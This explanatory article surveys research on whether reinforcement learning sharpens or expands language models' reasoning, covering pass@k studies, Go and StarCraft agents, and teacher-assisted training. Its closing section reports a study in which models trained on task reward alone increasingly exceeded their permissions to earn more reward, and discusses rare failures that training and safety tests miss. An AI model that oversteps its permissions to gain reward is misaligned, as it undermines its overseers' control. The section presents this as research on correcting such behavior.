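Pass@1 rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and pass@256 fell mostly after that. Overfitting to the 2,000 training problems does not fully explain the fall, because pass@256 dropped on those problems too, from 67.2% to 64.3%. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on the held-out problems ranging from 67.0% to 69.7%. None of them raised coverage much, and a clear drop appeared only with longer training.

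The base model solved nearly every problem that the RL-trained model solved. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and the RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 programming problems, the RL-trained model failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model didn't. In a check on only two problems, the base model also gave the RL-trained model's responses about as high a probability per token as its own more likely responses.

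Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested.

In a later conference presentation, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a stronger model trained by RL without SFT. They limit their conclusion to the open-source community's current RL methods and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps and tool use might change it.

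### Problems gained and problems lost

Those who argue that reinforcement learning expands a model's abilities often cite ProRL, a recipe for unusually long RL training that Nvidia researchers and others published in 2025. It combines GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers reported solutions that sampling the base model alone did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had struggled.

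*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of this kind and shows why the resets matter. When the researchers simply extended a run, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. In other runs, progress stalled while the KL divergence from the reference jumped. Resetting the reference and the optimizer made training stable again, and each reset also lets the policy move further from where it started.

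Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested ProRL and several other RL-trained models problem by problem. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed the check, with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other tasks. A second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

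| RL-trained model | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion (mathematics only) | 83 | 104 |

Some of these changes are luck. A model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it during the test, so two runs of an unchanged model would also differ. Luck alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses. The gap between gains and losses is small enough to be luck for Phi-4 and OLMo-2, but not for ProRL and Skywork.

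Results on individual puzzles show that even a large improvement can count as sharpening. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles with one attempt, while its starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. On a second task, which used graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL solved 88% with one attempt and the starting model solved none. Wu and colleagues classify this result as expansion, although the starting model solved 90% of the puzzles with 4,096 attempts. On a task that required counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

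Part of ProRL's apparent advantage on such puzzles came from formatting. The starting model often wrote fractions or lists in a form that the checking program rejected, while ProRL, which had trained on the same family of puzzles, generally used the expected form. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more answer formats before comparing the two models.

The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had also already learned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so it was not a pretrained model in the usual sense. The 175 lost problems are therefore losses relative to this distilled model.

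Wu and colleagues also compared imitation with RL by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL-trained model solved 41% of problems and the SFT-trained model 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT-trained model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the RL-trained model 55%. RL reduced the number of solved problems on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none.

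In theory, RL need not cause such losses. Wu and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on whether a response is correct, the best policy under a KL penalty never makes a correct response less likely, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. The observed losses must come from how training works in practice. For instance, small groups of rollouts can miss rare correct answers, or updates for one problem can change the model's behavior on others.

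### Gains at the edge of pretraining

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data most models were pretrained on, which makes it hard to tell whether RL taught them something new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves. They used arithmetic word problems about settings such as zoos and schools, with difficulty set by the number of operations needed. Their models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations.

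They then applied GRPO to problems from different ranges of difficulty. On the familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved sometimes but not reliably, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems longer than the familiar ones. It also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. RL on problems that were already familiar, or far beyond the model's range, did not produce the same gains.

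A solution counted only if its answer and all its intermediate steps were correct, so the gain at k = 128 did not come from lucky guesses.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a new story setting. Pretraining problems in this setting had only two operations, while those in a familiar setting covered the full range up to 20. When the new setting made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to teach the model to solve longer problems in it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The model's correct solutions to the longer problems often had structures unlike those it had seen in the familiar setting, so it was not simply copying them with new words.

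These results fit the role of coverage, since RL combined steps that pretraining had already made available and failed when those steps were almost absent. However, the problems are simpler than real mathematics because they all use the same few arithmetic operations. Also, a pretrained model that fails 128 times might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, so some results that count as expansion at k = 128 could count as sharpening in a test with as many attempts as Wu and colleagues'.

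### RL before and after SFT

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether the result depends on doing SFT before RL. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of which were mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained several versions, including one with only RL, one with SFT on a single worked solution per problem, and one with the same SFT followed by RL on the same problems. They continued every run until it stopped improving.

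On grade-school math problems, direct RL after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, even though the RL-only model never trained on the worked solutions.

Direct RL also raised pass@32, so the model could solve more problems within 32 attempts. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes largely from the earlier SFT stage, not from RL itself. They argue that SFT has already shown the model solutions to the training problems, so RL refines those solutions instead of discovering others.

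The contrast between direct RL and SFT followed by RL depends partly on which model is used as the baseline. SFT raised pass@32 substantially, RL then lowered it slightly, and the final result was similar to that of direct RL. Suppose the pretrained model scores 30%, SFT raises this to 62%, and RL then lowers it to 60%. Comparing the last two scores suggests sharpening, while comparing the first and last suggests expansion. Direct RL that went from 30% to 60% would look like pure expansion, even though the two final models would be equally capable on this measure.

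The experiment shows that SFT can provide the gain in coverage before RL begins, but it is weaker evidence that SFT prevents RL from finding solutions it otherwise would have. To test the explanation directly, one could apply RL after SFT to problems outside the SFT data. If RL then raised pass@32, familiarity with the solutions would be the likely cause of the sharpening.

The early results were also unstable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs that differed only in their random seed barely improved, and one of them ended with a lower pass@32 despite nearly the same training reward as a successful run. In an earlier web version of the study, *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and their coauthors say they ran four seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best. RL can therefore produce the rise from 2% to 18% at that stage, but a single run usually won't.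 The instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

### Twenty-three solutions instead of one

The dataset contained about 23 correct solutions per problem, so Bansal and colleagues repeated the SFT runs with all of them. SFT now had a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct RL, and adding RL afterward gave the highest pass@1 of any recipe.

We would expect this result if varied demonstrations provide coverage and RL turns that coverage into reliability. It also means that SFT does not always narrow a model. But the larger SFT set had about 23 times as many examples as well as more variety, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of size. A fairer test of variety would use the same number of examples in both sets, as Zhang, Wu and Li did in their experiments with diverse and similar solutions.

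Bansal and colleagues consider one solution per problem the more realistic case, because writing many good solutions usually requires expensive human work or a stronger model. The version with 23 solutions per problem may be closer to practice for a developer who already has a strong model to generate them.

SFT on either dataset lowered the average score on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL barely changed the scores.

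### Harder problems need better pretraining

Direct RL was less successful on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. According to the earlier web version, it raised pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5 to 10%. Unlike on the grade-school problems, it did not catch up with SFT, or with SFT followed by RL, at any point in pretraining.

The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they pretrained a model with four billion parameters on the same data. It scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but RL did not improve it any more than the smaller one. Second, they kept the model at one billion parameters and added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining. RL then produced much larger gains, and direct RL matched SFT on the competition problems.

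Some of the added text was close to the test, with more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or programs. Pretraining on these tokens trains the model to imitate worked solutions, as SFT does, only earlier. The experiment therefore shows that a model can get the necessary coverage from pretraining, which makes a separate SFT stage less important, but not that RL can do without demonstrations on hard problems.

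In a separate test on grade-school problems, training with 5 rollouts per problem took less computation than training with 64 and led to similar final results, even on problems that the model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. The model could still solve these problems occasionally, however, so the test is weak evidence about solutions that appear once in thousands of attempts.

Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both the grade-school and the competition problems.

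### Training on rewards and demonstrations together

Bansal and colleagues also tried training on scored rollouts and worked solutions at the same time. At each step, their method, parallel averaging, computes one update from each kind of data, starting from the same weights, and then applies the average of the two updates to those weights. Each update has its own optimizer, so large gradients from one kind of training do not distort the step size of the other.

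At every checkpoint tested, this method gave the highest pass@32 of any recipe that used one solution per problem. It also preserved the model's general abilities about as well as direct RL did. Its pass@1 was lower than that of direct RL or SFT alone, although the abstract describes the method as better across metrics.

Coverage may be higher because the worked solutions keep supplying approaches that the model's own rollouts rarely contain. The lower pass@1 may matter less if later RL can turn that coverage into single-attempt success. The researchers did not test this, and they weighted the two updates equally throughout.

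### Why the results disagree

SFT cannot be the only cause of sharpening. Yue and colleagues found sharpening in mathematics when RL started directly from pretrained models, and Wu and colleagues found it in four of six tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The experiments also differ in several ways besides SFT.

| Experiment | Model before RL | Most attempts per problem | Coverage after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
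| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | Pretrained | 1,024 | Lower |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 8,192 in mathematics | Lower overall |
| Zhang and colleagues, familiar problems | Pretrained | 128 | Unchanged |
| Zhang and colleagues, longer problems | Pretrained | 128 | Higher |
| Bansal and colleagues, direct RL | Pretrained | 32 | Higher |
| Bansal and colleagues, RL after SFT | Trained on one solution per problem | 32 | Slightly lower |

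The most obvious difference between the studies is the number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds to overtake the RL-trained versions. With 1,024 attempts, Bansal and colleagues' pretrained checkpoints might overtake their RL-trained versions too.

The models also had different amounts of room to improve. Qwen2.5-7B could already solve all but 19 of the 500 problems (96.2%) in one standard math benchmark when given 256 attempts at each. But Bansal and colleagues' earliest checkpoints failed almost every grade-school problem on the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues deliberately varied this room and found both sharpening and expansion in the same model, depending on whether pretraining had covered the problems.

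We can also infer little from the label "pretrained" about how many worked solutions a model has seen. Many developers add a stage of training on selected reasoning data before SFT, and Zhang and colleagues cite such a stage as a likely reason Qwen models respond so well to RL. If Qwen2.5's training included many worked solutions, RL on it resembles RL after SFT more closely than the label suggests. Yue and colleagues could not check this because they did not control the pretraining data.

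Bansal and colleagues' finding is therefore more useful as a statement about the order of training stages than about SFT in particular. Whichever stage first teaches the model to solve a class of problems will produce the rise in coverage, and a later stage on the same problems will have less to add. A lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain sharpening, however, because coverage sometimes falls well below its starting level. Wu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with RL for 300 steps and saw its pass@256 on a set of Olympiad problems fall from 88.0% to 79.7%.

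### Lucky guesses

A lucky guess counts toward pass@k as much as a sound solution does. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once with 1,024 attempts per problem, and 99.97% with 8,192. Language models do not guess uniformly, but with this many attempts, one correct answer is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem.

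Guessing could favor the base model, because its answers vary more, which gives it more chances to be right by accident. Over 32 responses per math problem, the entropy of the final answers averaged 1.30 for ProRL's starting model and 0.66 for ProRL, roughly the variety of four equally common answers compared with two.

To rule this out, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, after removing those a model could guess without reasoning, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model.

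Such solutions are not easy to judge. The paper prints one AIME solution as an example of correct reasoning by the base model. The solution uses a valid formula and reaches the right answer, 73, but it makes two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Base models also overtook RL-trained ones on programming, and this result is harder to dismiss because a program that passes a full set of tests is unlikely to be a lucky guess. However, Tu and colleagues note that gains from RL are often larger on metrics that require a valid chain of reasoning than on those that check only the answer. Scoring only the answer can therefore hide some of what RL improves, even if it does not fully explain why base models overtook RL-trained ones.

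Tu and colleagues also warn that many reported gains come from unequal tests, in which the RL-trained model gets more samples or a different way of averaging them. Benchmark problems that appeared in the pretraining data also distort the results. They could help the base model in particular, since it might reproduce a memorized answer in one of its many attempts.

### Finite budgets and sampling settings

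A model that fails 8,192 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level. With unlimited attempts, almost any model would eventually succeed. The line between sharpening and expansion therefore depends on how many attempts we consider practical.

If a model goes from almost never succeeding on a 20-vertex graph to succeeding 88% of the time, its users have gained a new ability, regardless of what the starting model could do with 4,096 attempts. The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters more for further training, because a later round of RL cannot easily reinforce solutions that an earlier round has made rare.

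Sampling settings can also hide part of what a model can produce. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with the same 95% cutoff for rare tokens as in the Codex tests. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to 97.5% and 2.5%. If the software applies the cutoff after the temperature, as is common, it removes the second token, and no number of attempts will produce a solution that needs it.

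RL training usually samples more freely than testing does. Yue and colleagues trained their own models at a temperature of 1, so rollouts could contain steps that the test settings would have made rare or removed. The base model might therefore already have been able to produce a solution that appears only after RL.

Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's, but this did not restore the coverage that RL had reduced. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. With more randomness, the model may phrase a solution in more ways and still arrive at the same few answers. ProRL's results suggest this, since the ProRL model's individual tokens became more random during RL while its final answers became less varied.

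### New mathematical results

By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

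Nobody had these answers, so no demonstration contained them. Systems that begin with imitation can therefore produce results that are not in their data. This rules out the strongest version of the claimed limit, that a model can only reproduce solutions people have already written.

But we cannot tell from the results how likely the base model was to take each step. Suppose a proof requires 200 choices and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.9. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts, which puts the proof far out of practical reach even though each correct step is likely. If RL raised the probability of each correct choice to 0.99, the model would succeed 13% of the time.

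Tao's remark about brute force does not settle the question either. Sampling a model trained on a great deal of algebra is very different from searching blindly through possible formulas, and the base model might have made the right idea much more likely than chance. RL is also only one possible source of the success. Long searches, software tools and guidance from mathematicians can all contribute, and a system can discard many failed attempts when a result is quick to check.

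The developers could get closer to an answer by measuring the probability the base model gives each token of a finished proof. The average would not be enough, because one decisive step with a probability of one in a billion would barely affect an average over thousands of tokens. They would also have to consider other wordings of the same step, since the base model might give a low probability to particular words but a much higher one to the mathematical step.

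## Can exploration or outside help make up for actions missing from the demonstrations?

Two of the best-known results from game-playing programs conflict on this question. In Go, a program trained without any human games became stronger than earlier programs that had started by copying human moves. In StarCraft II, however, a program trained without human data barely learned to play.

### Go with and without human games

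AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a professional Go player on a full-sized board, began with imitation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. They then used RL to improve a copy of the network by having it play against its own earlier versions. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only by imitation.

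In matches, AlphaGo chose its moves by tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations. A policy network suggested which moves to examine, and a value network estimated who would win from the resulting positions. The imitation network was a weaker player than the RL network, but its suggestions worked better in the search. The researchers' explanation is that humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while RL concentrates on the single best one. The search could use this variety because it could evaluate the suggested moves itself.

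AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, started from random play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to give each move a probability and to predict the winner. Before each move, a search of 1,600 simulations used the network to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network alone. Training then moved the network's probabilities toward the search's choices and its prediction toward the actual result, which made the next search stronger.

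After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version of Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master used almost the same algorithm but, unlike Zero, had started from human games.

Silver and colleagues warn that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained only to reproduce expert decisions. Their most direct evidence is a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained to predict human moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, became the stronger player within a day. Since the human-trained network received no RL, this comparison does not show that starting with imitation limits what RL can achieve later. AlphaGo Zero's match against Master comes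 closer to testing that, but Master also relied on handcrafted features, so its use of human games may not explain its defeat.

AlphaGo Zero got the information that demonstrations would have supplied from its search and the rules of the game. To decide which move to examine next, the search adds a bonus to each move's estimated value, in proportion to

P(a) · √n / (1 + n(a))

where P(a) is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of simulations so far, and n(a) is the number that tried this move. A move the network considers very unlikely gets almost no bonus, so the search might never examine it. During self-play, the researchers therefore took a quarter of P(a) at the current position from random noise, which falls mostly on a small number of moves. If a move with a network probability of 0.0001 happens to receive a tenth of the noise, its P(a) rises to about 0.025,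 or 250 times as high.

The program simulates an unlikely move before deciding whether to play it, so a bad one wastes only computation, whereas a robot trying random actions has to perform them.

### StarCraft II

AlphaStar (2019) plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked human players, and 44 days of RL raised that to 99.8%.

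To find out how much the human data contributed, the researchers ran shorter experiments on one map with one type of army. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, with a bot that never acts rated 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

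Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in Very Easy opponent, which was rated 418. Starting from imitation was only part of the benefit of human data, since RL from the imitated policy added just 84 points and the KL penalty added another 380.

The KL penalty seems to have helped exploration here by stopping the policy from dropping human strategies before it had learned to use them well, though KL penalties are usually thought to restrict what RL can find. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will win less often, so RL discourages building them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them effectively.

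These experiments were limited to 10 billion steps, so they do not rule out that an agent without human data could succeed with more training.

### Why Go needed no demonstrations

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns. In StarCraft, AlphaStar has roughly 10^26 choices at each step and takes thousands of actions per game. The 10^26 figure overstates the difficulty because many of the choices have nearly the same effect, but random play still covers far less of what matters in StarCraft than in Go. AlphaStar also had no search to correct its policy. It could not see everything the opponent did, and its designers chose a method that needed no model of how the game would unfold.

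Self-play gives a beginner Go program a steady supply of rewards. Two programs that play at random are evenly matched, and every game has a winner, so each wins about half the time. If a beginner program played only against professionals, it would almost always lose and learn nothing from the results. As the program improves, so does its opponent, so the difficulty stays about right without anyone adjusting it.

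StarCraft agents can play against themselves too, but they may keep changing strategy without getting stronger overall, because strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league of current and past agents. Struggling agents met each opponent with a probability proportional to x(1 − x), where x was their chance of beating it. They were about 13 times as likely to face an opponent they beat half the time as one they beat 2% of the time.

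Language models resemble AlphaStar more than AlphaGo Zero. They choose among many thousands of tokens at every step, and math problems do not get easier to match a weak model, as opponents do in self-play. If none of a model's attempts even partly succeeds, a reward for the final answer cannot guide its learning the way evenly matched games do.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without SFT. They suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit exploration. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

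Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model that had already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human text. That model solved nearly one in six AIME problems before RL began, so RL had successes to reinforce from the start.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so the developers began DeepSeek-R1's training with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by RL and further rounds of both. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. The examples evidently did not prevent R1 from reaching a high score, but R1 also had more training than R1-Zero, so it is impossible to tell whether they helped or hurt its mathematics.

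### Teacher solutions for problems just out of reach

For problems on which every rollout fails, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add help from a teacher before applying RL. Each round of their method has three steps:

1. The current model attempts every training problem up to 256 times. The number of attempts it needs for its first correct answer measures how hard the problem is for that model.
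2. A teacher model writes structured solutions to between 20 and 43 problems. The model has solved some of these only after many attempts and has never solved the others. It then trains on the solutions by SFT.
3. The model practices with GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes hard problems but also enough solvable ones to produce rewards.

The teacher supplies the new solution methods, and the solvable problems let the model practice them. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three math benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The appendix lists lower scores for three of the 15 model-benchmark pairs, which would reduce the average gain to about 7.8 points.

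The starting models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each model separately. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems they had previously solved. Gains outnumber losses by about six to one, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

The low scores before training are a bigger concern. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 AIME problems in 256 attempts. *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3-4B solved 17.4% of them on a single attempt. Something in the first set of tests, such as a short limit on response length, may have kept the models from solving problems they could already solve. If so, part of the improvement came from adapting to the test conditions.

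The later rounds did not always help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with 113 training problems that it could not solve in 256 attempts. This number fell to 41 after the first round but was 45 after the third. Qwen3-8B improved in every round, going from 88 unsolved problems to 71, 58 and then 48. However, ordinary RL gave it a higher pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks.

The method needs a teacher that can solve the problems, and the model has to learn something general from a few dozen solutions. This failed for many problems: of the 61 training problems that Qwen2.5-7B could not solve at the start, 40 remained unsolved after three rounds. The method also differs from ordinary RL in both its use of the teacher's solutions and its choice of practice problems, so the comparison does not show which mattered more.

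### Corrections inserted into the model's own attempts

A teacher's complete solution may be very different from anything the model would write, which can make it hard to learn from. Chen and colleagues instead let the model write most of the solution and have a second model, the helper, correct its mistakes. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts alone and eight with help. Their method, MInTRL, works as follows on math problems:

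1. The model writes up to 512 tokens, and the helper looks for the first wrong step.
2. If the helper finds one, it deletes everything from that step onward and writes up to 64 tokens of its own. The model then continues from there. This can happen up to four times per attempt.
3. A program checks the final answer. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the average of the eight unaided attempts, and less likely if it is below.

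When all eight unaided attempts fail, their average reward is zero, so a successful attempt with help still produces a learning signal. Training uses the helper only for the first 200 of 500 updates, and the remaining 300 are ordinary GRPO.

In one example, the model had to work out how many trees stood in a circle from the numbers two people gave to the same trees. It calculated that their starting points were 21 trees apart according to one clue and −97 according to the other, and concluded that no answer existed. The helper pointed out the apparent contradiction. The model then found that both could be true on a circle of 21 + 97 = 118 trees, the correct answer.

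### How far corrections can reach

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much such help can add. Suppose the policy gives the right next token a probability of at least ν at every position, and the helper supplies the right token at N positions. The policy alone would have produced each of those tokens with a probability of at least ν, and with help they are certain. Help can therefore make a correct response at most (1/ν)^N times as likely. If sampling normally finds only responses with a probability above ε, attempts with help can find only those to which the policy itself gives a probability above

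ε · ν^N

With ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, correcting two tokens could yield a response that the policy alone would produce only once in ten million attempts.

This is the most that help could achieve, and the actual benefit may be much smaller. If the policy already gives both corrected tokens a probability of 0.9, the response becomes only 1.23 times as likely. The theorem also assumes that every correct token has some minimum probability, so it does not cover an action that is entirely missing. N counts tokens, and the experiments allow up to 256 corrected tokens per attempt. With ν = 0.01, the bound would then allow an increase by a factor of 10^512, which is too large to be a practical limit.

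The theorem is more useful as an argument for keeping corrections few. The more tokens the helper supplies, the less likely the response may be under the model's own policy, and Chen and colleagues assume that the model can't learn from a response that is too unlikely. Consistent with this, their experiments had the best results when the helper wrote about 2% to 4% of the tokens, and too much correction was worse than none.

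### What the helper added

The table gives average accuracy on three math competitions at the end of training. The helper, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 43.1%.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 17.7% | 52.4% |
| SFT on the helper's solutions, then GRPO | 25.2% | 50.6% |
| MInTRL | 35.5% | 55.7% |

Help made the most difference for the weaker model, which scored almost 18 points higher than with GRPO alone but remained below the helper. The stronger model overtook the helper through GRPO alone, and corrections added only about 3 points. A model can surpass its helper because the reward depends on the answer, not on agreement with the helper. MInTRL also had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k up to 32, the largest number of attempts tested.

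A stronger helper did not always give better results. Qwen3-4B averaged 72.6% on programming benchmarks with the original helper, but 66.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model from another developer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's corrections were harder to learn from because they were less like what Qwen would write.

The helper can even be a copy of the model being trained, if the copy receives information that the model lacks. In one test, the copy received a private outline of the solution. Average math accuracy reached 52.3%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO. The missing information came from the outline, so this version still needs a person or system that can solve the problem.

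Corrections can also do harm. In one attempt, the model fixed its own sign error and got the right value, −1. The helper rejected this and inserted the wrong sign, and the model answered 1. The damage is limited because the wrong answer gets no reward, but if the helper often misjudges the model's work, it spoils attempts that would have succeeded.

### Reusing what an earlier run found

A developer without a stronger model can use the policy from an earlier RL run as the helper. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes EAPO, which trains the same base model twice. The first run is ordinary RL. The second restarts from the base model and generates 15 ordinary rollouts per problem, plus one in which the first run's policy can replace individual tokens.

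After the new policy chooses a token y, EAPO compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two policies give it:

δ = log π_new(y) − log π_earlier(y)

If δ is above 0.5, the new policy gives the token at least 1.65 times the probability that the earlier policy does. EAPO then replaces the token with one sampled from the earlier policy. It replaces fewer than 4% of the tokens in the assisted rollout. Training uses that rollout only if its final answer is correct, and the assistance stops after 60 steps.

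| Model and training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary RL | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, replaying the earlier run's complete solutions | 42.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EAPO | 43.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, ordinary RL | 45.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, EAPO | 49.7% | 72.8% |

Both runs start from the same model and learn from the same kind of reward, so EAPO brings in no outside knowledge. It passes choices that the first run discovered to the second policy, which can combine them with the greater variety of a fresh base model. That could explain why the second policy does better than the first. But EAPO needs the compute for two runs, so a fairer comparison would give ordinary RL the same total compute.

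The researchers acknowledge that the gains depend on the quality and diversity of the earlier policy. If the first run never learned a step that a problem requires, the second run is unlikely to get that step from the first run's policy. Repeating the process can build on rare successes, but it cannot replace a teacher when neither run has had any.

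## What does the limit mean for correcting unwanted behavior in language models?

RL can correct unwanted behavior by rewarding a better response or penalizing the bad one. Both act only on responses that appear in rollouts. A bad response that never appears there may still occur after release, when the model answers far more requests than it did in training.

### Penalties and rare failures

Penalties can work well against common failures. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes tasks in which a model could earn more reward by exceeding its permissions. Before RL, the model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this rate to 25.0%, but subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an attempt broke a rule raised it to 91.7%. The original model failed to complete the task safely in more than a quarter of its attempts, so training had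 plenty of good and bad attempts to compare.

Suppose a training run has a million rollouts. A failure that occurs in one in 100,000 rollouts should appear about ten times if its frequency stays the same. A failure that occurs in one in ten million has a 90% chance of never appearing, yet it would happen about 100 times a day in a model that handles a billion daily requests. Safety tests are even smaller than training runs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that these tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

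Even a failure that appears in training gets harder to remove as it becomes rarer. Suppose each penalty cuts the failure's probability by 20%, roughly the limit that clipping sets at ε = 0.2. On average, the one-in-100,000 failure would first appear after 100,000 rollouts, then after another 125,000, then after another 156,000. A million rollouts would reduce its probability only to about one in 350,000, and reaching one in ten million would take about 40 million rollouts.

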